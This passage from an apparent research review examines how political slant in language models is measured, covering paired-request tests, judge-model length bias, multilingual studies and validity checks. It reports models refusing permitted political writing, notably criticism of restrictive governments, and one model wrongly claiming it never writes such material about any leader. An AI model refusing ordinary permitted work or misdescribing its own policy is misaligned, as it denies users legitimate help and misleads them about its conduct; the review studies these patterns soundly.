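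Such a combination is unsurprising given Anthropic's training goals. According to its post, Claude should be able to give the best case for most viewpoints and should avoid volunteering political opinions. A model can learn to do both without changing which option it picks when it has to choose one. Anthropic's test includes some questions about what the model itself would support, but a model that declines both versions of a question counts as consistent, so those questions may never reveal a preference.

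### OpenAI's single score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the evaluation behind the 30% drop in bias that the company reported for GPT-5. Each of its 100 topics has five versions of a question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
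- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The judge then gives a final score from 0 to 1 that reflects all five. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

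OpenAI also looked at each kind of bias separately and found that refusals and dismissive language were rare, so refusals are less likely to have distorted these results. The final score could still be misleading for other models. OpenAI hasn't published a formula for combining the five parts, but if it were a simple average, a model that scored 0.5 for expressing opinions and 0 for everything else would get 0.10, the same as a model that scored 0.5 for refusals and 0 for everything else. If a developer trained the first model to refuse instead of giving opinions, its final score might not change.

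The combined score also doesn't show the direction of the slant. OpenAI reports that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models could have been amplifying liberal users' views or dismissing them, which would be opposite kinds of slant. The separate scores make amplification the likelier explanation, because they show that dismissive answers were rare.

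The questions are not true pairs either. On the US border, the mildly liberal question is about a group's motives (why conservatives oppose immigrants), while the mildly conservative one is about a policy's effects (the biggest costs of an open border). A good answer to one may therefore need more qualification than a good answer to the other.

None of the five parts measures hedging, and several reward it. An answer that attributes every view to someone else and covers all sides will score well regardless of what the model would say if pressed. Scoring answers this way is reasonable if the goal is a chatbot that stays neutral by default, which is what OpenAI says it wants. But the scores don't show how much of the 30% improvement comes from more hedging.

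OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 answered such a question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of those answers.

### Eleven models in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* applied paired requests on a much larger scale, with 16 languages, 14 topics and almost 74,000 passages. For each combination of model, language and topic (a "cell"), the model wrote ten passages for the topic, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

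The study's main measure is the *neutral point*, which is where a model's neutral passages fall between its own arguments for and against. Three embedding models turn each passage into a list of numbers, $x$, that represents its content. Within each cell, a logistic regression learns the weights $\hat\beta$ that best separate the passages for the topic from those against it. Each neutral passage then gets the score

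$$s(x) = 2\sigma(x^\top\hat\beta) - 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the item response models. If the regression gives a neutral passage a 70% chance of being an argument for the topic, its score is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. A score near −1 means that it reads like an argument against. The study standardizes and averages the results from the three embedding models.

This design should remove the effect of a constant hedging habit, much as the gap does. If a model hedges all its passages equally, hedging can't help the regression tell the two sides apart. But if the arguments against a topic contain more caveats, the regression may associate caveats with opposition. Neutral passages tend to contain many caveats, so they would then look more opposed to the topic than they are. None of the study's robustness checks rules this out.

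About 88% of the variation in neutral points was within cells, that is, between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic. The ten requests in a cell are worded differently, and the wording changes the score. Random sampling was not the main cause, since setting the temperature to zero for five models only lowered the within-cell share from 87.3% to 86.8%. A single cell's neutral point is therefore unreliable (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while averages over all 11 models are reliable (0.93). Of the 12% of variation between cells, differences involving language explained 62%, topic 26% and differences involving the model 12%.

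For a second measure, Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs of arguments for and against, and found 14.5% of them asymmetric. The model had helped the supporting side more in 13.4% of pairs and the opposing side more in 1.2%. Asymmetry was most common for gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. The judge also rated hedging and non-compliance from 1 to 5, and was instructed to ignore caveats when rating non-compliance so that the two ratings stayed separate. In the table, which shows some of the results, a positive gap means the model refused or hedged more when it had to argue *against* the topic.

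| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusal gap | Hedging gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.6% | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 98.8% | −0.02 | +0.29 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.8% | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.7% | +0.19 | +0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% | +0.06 | +0.37 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69.2% | +0.33 | +0.88 |
| All 11 models | 85.5% | +0.11 | +0.43 |

Separate scores are useful for a model like Mistral Large, which never refused and passed almost every pair but hedged the opposing case more. Kimi K2 had a small hedging gap and no refusal gap but failed many pairs, probably because the judge saw a difference in the quality of its arguments.

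The average hedging gap was positive in all 16 languages, ranging from +0.18 to +0.71. Hedging can also differ between languages for the same question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition.

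It is less clear how much of the asymmetry is political slant. The requests for the supporting side use words such as "advocating for" and "promoting", while those for the opposing side include "questioning", so some of them ask for a weaker text. Few people would make some of the opposing requests at all. One of the study's templates, for example, produces a request for a report opposing gender equality, but someone who objects to particular gender policies would hardly put it that way. A model may hedge such a report because the position is extreme, not because it is conservative. The requests can't explain all of the asymmetry, since Mistral Large got the same ones and treated nearly all the pairs evenly.

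The 14.5% also depends on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs that three judge models all graded, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% with Gemini to 97.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers read 12 of the pairs where these two disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11. In those 11, the model responded to the request for the opposing argument but answered a different question, rebutted each argument it listed, or gave a balanced overview instead. GPT-5.4 mini counted these responses as help. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did, and seems to have read the refusal scale backwards. All three agreed on which topics were worst and which side got less help, so those findings are more reliable than the overall rate.

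### Refusing to criticise a government

This section has so far mostly treated refusal as something to keep out of a slant score. Refusal can instead be seen as a political act, because a model that declines to write one side's leaflets helps the other side. In *Clash of Languages*, refusals to argue against a topic were nearly three times as common as refusals to argue for it, which gives this view some support. A study of how models treat political leaders supports it more strongly.

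The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board wrote its requests in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones.

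| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refuses more often overall than Llama 4 Maverick, but it refuses at almost the same rate whether or not the government being criticized punishes criticism. Llama 4 Maverick refuses only when asked to criticize governments that punish criticism. A combined refusal rate would hide this difference and make GPT-5.2 look worse.

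Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test and passed 94% of the pairs. In the Board's test, it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. Its answers sometimes included the claim that it never makes such material about any political leader. The two studies used different system prompts, but the results probably differ mainly because Anthropic's pairs are mostly about American politics. A model can be even-handed between Democrats and Republicans without being even-handed in every other political conflict.

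In *An Export We Don’t Want*, an account of the project, Board member Suzor argues that the models restrict everyone's expression by reflecting the rules of repressive governments. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the Board's finding with a policy statement on ideological distortion in answers to factual questions, which the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in the same month. A test for distorted answers would pass a model that gives no answer.

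User safety is another possible explanation for the pattern. The models often mentioned it, and a flyer against the Saudi government could get someone arrested, but the Board rightly warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused. Speech laws don't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may refuse more when a subject seems sensitive. The motive doesn't affect a measure of slant in outputs, because users get less criticism of some governments than of others either way.

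A bigger gap in the evidence is that the Board never asked for material *praising* these leaders. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also decline to write a flyer in support of Xi Jinping, it avoids Chinese politics altogether. If it would write one, its refusals favour him. Let $r$ be the refusal rate. The comparison that would settle this is

$$\big(r_{\text{criticise}} - r_{\text{praise}}\big)_{\text{restrictive}} - \big(r_{\text{criticise}} - r_{\text{praise}}\big)_{\text{permissive}}.$$

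A positive value would mean that the model avoids criticizing restrictive governments more than any general tendency to avoid writing about them would explain.

The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same leaders and institutions, and the answers sometimes lean the opposite way from the refusals. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick answered whether a user should support the authorities in a restrictive place, it said no, even though its refusals favor those governments. In a single score, the refusals and opinions would partly cancel out, just as strong left-wing and right-wing answers do on the Political Compass. However, the models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest when it was against a restrictive government, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk.

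Grok 4 Fast also treated governments evenly in its written answers but not in its yes-or-no answers. It refused none of the requests for critical material, but its yes-or-no answers were favourable to Taiwan's authorities 49% of the time, compared with 3% for the US and 0% for Turkey.

The model refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. This figure is harder to interpret because the Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides roughly equal weight without saying yes or no. The 41% could be mostly flat refusals for one group and mostly balanced discussions for the other.

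### When a refusal belongs in a slant score

If a model refuses matched requests from both sides about equally often, its refusals don't show which side it favours. Researchers should leave them out of the slant score and report the refusal rate next to it. GPT-5.2's refusals to criticise governments fit this pattern, at least in the comparison the Board made. OpenAI's final score counts such refusals as bias, which makes an unhelpful model look partisan.

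If the model refuses one side more often than the other, the difference is slant, and leaving it out would hide part of what users experience. It should still have its own score, including which side it favours, because a model's refusals and its expressed positions can favour different sides.

That number can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change the ranking. In *Clash of Languages*, GPT-5.4 mini refused 256 of 2,240 requests to argue against a topic and 107 of 2,240 requests to argue for it. Qwen-Plus refused 90 and 7, respectively. Qwen-Plus's refusals are more concentrated on one side (a ratio of about 13 to 1, against 2.4 to 1), but GPT-5.4 mini turns away more users because of the side they asked for (a difference of 6.7 percentage points, against 3.7). Reporting the refusal rate for each side lets readers calculate both measures.

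Small numbers limit what either measure can show. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused in about 57 of 2,700 answers (2.1%). If 35 of those refusals were on one side and 22 on the other, the imbalance could easily be due to chance.

Unequal refusal isn't always slant, since only one request in a pair may ask for something dangerous or false. The Board's models refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirize violence against leaders, in both permissive and restrictive places. A test that paired such a request with a peaceful one would show a large gap in refusals with no political meaning. Before calling a gap slant, a researcher should check that a model with a consistent policy would treat both requests the same way.

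Some questions, such as which party a user should vote for, don't name a side. When a model refuses to answer one, researchers have no matched request to compare it with, and the refusal doesn't show what the answer would have been. They therefore have no basis for counting the refusal towards either side. They can report how often the model refuses and how low or high its overall score could have been if it had answered.

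## How length and cautious wording affect the people and models that judge slant

The person or judge model scoring a written answer for slant sees its length and tone as well as its position, and all three may affect the score.

### What a longer answer does to the score

Suppose each sentence a chatbot writes about politics has a 40% chance of making a left-leaning point, a 10% chance of making a right-leaning one and a 50% chance of making neither. Even with these chances fixed, an answer's slant score can change a lot with its length.

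| Measure | 2 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one left-leaning point | 64% | almost 100% |
| Answers with left-leaning points only | 56% | 12% |
| Left-leaning share of all partisan points | 80% | 80% |

Longer answers contain more passages that a coder can mark as partisan, so counting answers with any left-leaning point makes the chatbot look more slanted as it writes more. They also have more room for counter-arguments, so counting one-sided answers makes it look less slanted. If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the chances of a left-leaning and a right-leaning point, the share of $n$-sentence answers with left-leaning points only is

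$$(1-p_R)^n-(1-p_L-p_R)^n.$$

Length can also affect the score because judges may rate a longer answer as better just for being longer. This matters most for paired requests, where judges compare the quality of two answers.

The typical length of a model's answers, like its general level of hedging, is a habit with no political direction. But a difference in length between the two sides can be part of the slant. A model that writes 600 words for one position and 200 for the opposite one has given the first more help. As an example of a pair of responses that should score badly, Anthropic describes three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other. It also warns that checking only for equal length would miss subtler differences, such as more persuasive language on one side.

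### What happens when a word limit is removed

When the Washington Post tested the main chatbots, it limited answers to 30 words and asked for writing at a 9th grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with and without these instructions. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
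|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication, all instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit accounts for a drop of roughly 20 percentage points for each model. The further drop in the last row is unrelated to length, because that row also restricts the questions to those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

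The other instructions mattered too, especially for GPT-5.5. One told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time in the original test, so a 30-word limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided.

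The essay is right that the Post's measure depends heavily on the prompt, but most of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned left when it had room to mention the other side. When two newer models rescored its longer answers to the remaining questions, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although only 15.8% omitted the right-leaning arguments altogether. For Claude, the figures were 29.5% and 0%.

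### Do judge models prefer longer answers?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a judge model's rating of political slant changes with length when the position stays the same. The available evidence comes from judges of quality or correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer is longer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer is shorter}}.$$

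In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which used spoken dialogues, judge models had a length bias of +17.3% and human judges had one of +12.9%, where a positive value means that the judge favours long answers. Some of this preference may be justified, since longer answers often contain more useful information. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judge models gave longer answers higher scores, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the analysis took human scores into account.

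*AudioJudge* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by looking at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every judge model still preferred the longer answer. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems being judged, because ties made up only about 20% of the data. Length bias is a bigger problem for political pairs, because most pairs from an even-handed model should be close to ties, where length has the most influence.

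Judges can also prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, on school maths problems. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise, a length bias of about +34 points. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise, with biases from about −8 to −25 points. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a judge's scores were almost unrelated to length (correlations of at most 0.15). Researchers therefore can't correct for length by assuming that a judge prefers longer answers and subtracting a standard amount from those answers' scores.

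Length can make a judge less accurate without biasing it in a consistent direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judge models on six datasets. On three of the datasets, accuracy generally fell as answers got longer, but on a fourth, some judges did better with longer answers.

### Finding and correcting a length effect

If people have rated some of the same answers, a researcher can check whether the judge rewards length more than they do. Let $J_i$ be the judge's score for answer $i$, $H_i$ the average human score and $\ell_i$ the answer's length. The check fits

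$$J_i-H_i = \beta_0+\beta_1\ell_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where a non-zero $\beta_1$ means that length affects the judge and people differently. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on judging language learners' writing, demonstrates this with simulated data that contain a built-in preference for length. The judge's score rose by 0.23 points more than the human score for each standard deviation of length. None of the tutorial's earlier reliability checks had detected the problem, because judges that share a preference agree with each other.

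For slant ratings, the regression should be run separately on left-wing and right-wing texts. If the judge rated longer texts as more partisan, left-wing scores would become more negative with length and right-wing scores more positive, and the two effects could cancel out in a single regression.

A different regression corrects for length when judges choose between two answers. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it out for comparing a model $m$ with a baseline $b$. In simplified form, the probability $q$ that the judge prefers $m$ is

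$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = (\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+g_x,$$

where $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in ability, $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect, $s$ sets the scale for length, and $g_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word counts for less as the gap grows. Setting the length term to zero gives the judge's expected preference between answers of equal length.

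The same idea could work for paired political requests, with the left-wing answer in place of $m$ and the right-wing answer in place of $b$. Suppose the quality difference is 0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, $g_x$ is zero and the left-wing answer is longer by exactly $s$. The judge then prefers the left-wing answer with probability 0.73, compared with 0.60 if the answers were equally long.

That correction can remove real slant. If the left-wing answer is longer because the model gave more evidence for that side, the corrected figure understates the slant. Researchers should therefore also publish the uncorrected result and each side's average answer length. The regression also needs pairs whose length gaps vary. If the left-wing answer is always longer by the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

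### When graders disagree about cautious answers

Anthropic compared graders for its paired-request test on 250 prompts, and their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs with non-answers that only said the issue is complex and people have different perspectives, while Claude failed those pairs. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how much a grader penalizes a polite non-answer. The original instructions ask for equally helpful responses, so Claude's grading seems closer to what Anthropic wanted to measure.

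The essay on the Washington Post's test reports a similar disagreement. Its two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, differed mostly on answers written without the word limit. Fable 5 counted some answers as giving both sides because they discussed right-leaning ideas, even if they gave them little credence. Here the Claude model was more lenient, so neither company's models are always stricter.

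Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test's public repository, gives the correlations between the overall scores that different graders assigned.

| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Graders from the same company agree more, and hedging has the lowest correlation in both columns. Anthropic concludes that the results don't depend strongly on the grader. This conclusion is reasonable for the broad pattern, but if the correlations cover only the six models in the main test, a value of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.98.

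Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa for the two models, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. If the 92% and the kappa describe the same grades, chance alone would produce about 82% agreement.

The share of answers that count as hedged also depends on the grader. Anthropic normally counted an answer as hedged if Claude gave at least a 50% probability to one of the two highest hedging ratings. To match GPT-5's ratings, it had to lower that threshold to 10%. GPT-5 apparently rated many answers as heavily hedged that Claude rated as fairly direct, so hedging rates from different graders aren't comparable without this kind of adjustment.

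Graders who agree perfectly could still share a political error. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked language models to classify news articles. The models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge with the same bias would often rate balanced answers as left-leaning.

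### How users see slant

Another approach is to ask the people who use chatbots. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) gave 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 head-to-head evaluations of the anonymized answers, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

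The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Users then saw less of a left lean and rated the answers as higher in quality. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. Stanford GSB reports that the neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". One answer on the death penalty acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments from both sides and ended by saying there was no widespread consensus.

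This is good evidence that a simple instruction can make answers seem fairer to users. But the instruction changed both the arguments and the use of cautious words, so it isn't clear which made the difference. A developer could add only the cautious words, such as "careful consideration", to an answer that still favours one side. To find out whether users would notice, a study would have to show them the same arguments with and without the cautious words.

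User ratings also can't replace a measure of the positions a model expresses. If Democrats and Republicans rate the same answer differently, the difference comes from the readers. But when both groups see an answer as left-leaning, as they did with most of these models, it is hard to dismiss their ratings as partisan grievance.

### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers in which very small differences in judges' ratings matter. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated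 every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge saw all four answers together in random order, without knowing which had used memory.

Asking twice under each setting shows how much ratings vary by chance. Ratings of an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than ratings of two answers without memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The researchers call the results preliminary.

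A larger gap between the settings shows only that memory changes the rating, though they describe the 0.12 as showing that personalized answers contain more partisan slant. In one of their examples, the answer to a Republican's question about Ohio's Senate race was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so it moved towards the user's party by becoming less slanted.

The judges also seem to have disagreed on the answer that scored −1.5. If each judge gives whole numbers and the score is their average, they were at least one point apart, which is about ten times the average effect of memory. They must have agreed on another answer, which scored −3. Averaging over many answers can still reveal a small effect despite such disagreements, as long as the judges' errors don't depend on whether memory was on.

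Length probably doesn't explain why answers moved towards the user's party. Answers with memory were 3% shorter, according to a passage Tameez (2026) quotes in a Nieman Lab item. If the shortening was similar for everyone, it would not move answers to Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. A change in caution could, if memory made ChatGPT blunter with users who agreed with it. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone and attribute the effect to what the answers emphasize. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

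### Rewriting the same position

Any study can measure how much its judge reacts to style. The researcher collects texts that argue for known positions on both sides and rewrites each in four versions: short and blunt, short and cautious, long and blunt, and long and cautious. The judge then rates all the versions in random order. Here are hypothetical average ratings on the Princeton scale.

| Version | Left-wing texts | Right-wing texts |
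|---|---|---|
| Short, blunt | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Long, blunt | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| Short, cautious | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Long, cautious | −1.4 | +1.0 |

Let $D_L$ and $D_R$ be the changes in the ratings of left-wing and right-wing texts when the style changes. Then

$$\text{pull to the middle}=\frac{D_L-D_R}{2}, \qquad \text{shift}=\frac{D_L+D_R}{2}.$$

Caution changes the left-wing ratings by +0.8 and the right-wing ratings by −1.2. The pull is 1.0, so this judge would rate a cautious chatbot one point more moderate than a blunt one with the same positions. The shift is −0.2, so caution also makes texts look slightly more left-wing. Length has no shift and a pull of −0.2, so it makes both sides look slightly more extreme.

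The rewritten versions must keep the same position, which is harder with political texts than with maths problems. *One Bias After Another* lengthened solutions by asking a model to add explanation and context while keeping the same answer. Doing this to a political essay would add arguments. *Penalizing Length* (2025), on judging translations, separates adding correct content from using more words for the same content, and a political study should do the same. Changing how cautious a text sounds without changing its position is harder still, because "taxes should probably fall" is a weaker claim than "taxes should fall". People who don't know the purpose of the study should check that each version still supports the same policy. Caution should have some effect on the score if the judge is told to rate how strongly a text favours a side, but none if the judge is told only to identify which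 side it favours.

The judge's ratings may also be too coarse to show small changes. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues had language models rate political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Weighting the possible ratings by their probabilities, as Debevc and colleagues did with Compass answers, gave better measurements than using the single number the model wrote, and so did asking which of two texts was more extreme.

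The more cautious wording shifts a judge's scores, the larger a gap between chatbots must be to suggest a real difference in slant. With a judge like the hypothetical one, a half-point gap could arise entirely because one chatbot is cautious more often. An effect of 0.1 points, the size found in the Princeton audit, could appear if memory changed the tone of one answer in ten.

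## How to test whether a slant measure is valid

Rewriting the same texts in different styles tests only the judge, but a slant score also depends on the prompts, the answer format and the scoring rule. To check the whole procedure, researchers have to ask whether the final score supports its intended use. Psychologists call this *validity*. A score can be valid for one use but not another. Validity differs from *reliability*, which is how consistent the score is across repeated measurements.

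### Why a repeatable score can miss ideology

Suppose a researcher counts words such as "however" and "complex" in a chatbot's answers and calls the result a moderation score. If the chatbot gives the same answers every time, the count is reliable. But a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one that write in the same cautious style would get the same count, so the count doesn't measure ideology.

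Many slant scores probably mix position and style. A simple version of such a score is

$$X = aP + bH + e,$$

where $P$ is the position the model expresses, $H$ is how much it hedges, and $e$ is chance. If the three are unrelated, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{a^2\sigma_P^2+b^2\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_X^2}, \qquad r_{XP}^2 = \frac{a^2\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance and $r_{XP}$ is the correlation between the score and the position. Reliability counts hedging as signal because hedging is stable too. If position explains 10% of the variance in the score, hedging 85% and chance 5%, the reliability is an excellent 0.95, but the score correlates with position at only 0.32. More runs would remove the chance part and barely change that correlation.

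In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a large Qwen model rated documents on three scales, including how much concern they expressed about safety and about rights. Its ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs (at least 0.994, where 1 is perfect). The paper warns that this agreement shows only consistency, and recommends first asking whether the ratings and the instrument used to check them refer to the same quantity.

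### A two-by-two test

A researcher can test a measure on models whose position and style are known in advance. The test needs a left-leaning and a right-leaning model, each in one version that commits to its positions and one that hedges. The researcher can produce the lean through further training on partisan texts, as in the study by Wachter and colleagues, or through hidden instructions, as in the persuasion experiment. If the measure is valid, its position score should change with the lean but not the hedging, and its hedging score should change with the hedging but not the lean.

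All the scores in this table are invented. Position runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and hedging from 0 to 1.

| Model made to | Position (passes) | Hedging (passes) | Position (fails) | Hedging (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left and commit | −0.62 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Lean left and hedge | −0.60 | 0.71 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lean right and commit | +0.61 | 0.12 | +0.60 | 0.10 |
| Lean right and hedge | +0.59 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.60 |

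In the measure that passes, changing the side moves the position score by about 1.2 points, while hedging moves it by only 0.02. In the measure that fails, hedging moves both sides' position scores three quarters of the way to zero, as midpoint coding would if the model hedged on three quarters of the items. The failing measure's hedging score is also 0.20 higher for the left-leaning versions, perhaps because its list of cautious words includes some common in left-wing writing.

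In the failing position score, the effects of hedging on the two sides (+0.45 and −0.45) cancel out, so the researcher should calculate how much hedging narrows the gap between them:

$$\text{shrinkage} = 1-\frac{P_{\text{right, hedge}}-P_{\text{left, hedge}}}{P_{\text{right, commit}}-P_{\text{left, commit}}}.$$

This gives 0.75 for the measure that fails (1 − 0.30/1.20) and 0.03 for the one that passes.

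The test works only if the models do what the researcher intended. When Debevc and colleagues told models to play an authoritarian left-winger, most of them did not move in the authoritarian direction. An unchanged score would then reflect the failed instruction rather than a flaw in the measure. People who don't know which version wrote each text should therefore first confirm which side the text takes and how much it hedges. If they find that the left-leaning versions do hedge more, the 0.20 difference is correct.

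Readers must also be able to identify the position of each hedged version. If a model qualifies everything, its position score should be recorded as missing, not zero. A measure that separates four extreme versions may still miss the small differences between commercial chatbots, so the researcher should add milder versions and repeat the test on several unrelated models.

### A position score that counts nuance as left-wing

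*PoliticsBench* includes part of this test. Its three judge models scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control response on the benchmark's scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). The averages were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The scores clearly separated the left-leaning response from the right-leaning one, but the balanced response scored left of center. None of the controls varied the hedging while keeping the political leaning fixed.

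The scoring formula may explain the +15.5. The judges rate each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The benchmark subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies by a weight and adds up the results. Moral certainty has a weight of −1, so it counts as conservative, and "nuanced pragmatism" has a weight of +0.875, so it counts as liberal. A response rated 5 for certainty and 18 for nuance gets 5 + 7 = 12 points towards the liberal end from these two traits, whatever policy it supports.

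Hedging style affects the comparison between models. In the paper's breakdown by trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores +27.6 overall and Grok 4.1 scores −17.8. (Grok's average in the main results is −7.81, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Certainty and nuance, which reflect how the models argue, account for 14.5 of the 45.4 points between them, or about a third. Without those two traits, Claude would score +20.9 and Grok −10.1, so they would still be on opposite sides.

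According to the paper, the traits it measures are ones that political psychology links to the left or the right, including styles of reasoning. Including those styles is a mistake when measuring expressed positions, because a firm argument for a wealth tax then scores as less liberal because it is firm. It may be reasonable when describing a whole political personality.

*PoliticsBench* scores commitment separately from position, on a scale from 0 (refusal or no stance) to 5. Average commitment rose from 3.08 on direct political questions to 4.47 in the role-play scenarios. Position changed by an average of only 0.61 points between the first and last stages of the role-play. That is encouraging, but this comparison excludes any change in position between the direct questions and the role-play, when commitment rose.

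### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The two-by-two test requires models that researchers have altered, but a test that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 works with unaltered respondents. The researcher measures at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Different measures of the same trait should agree (*convergent validity*), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these two requirements as the core of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

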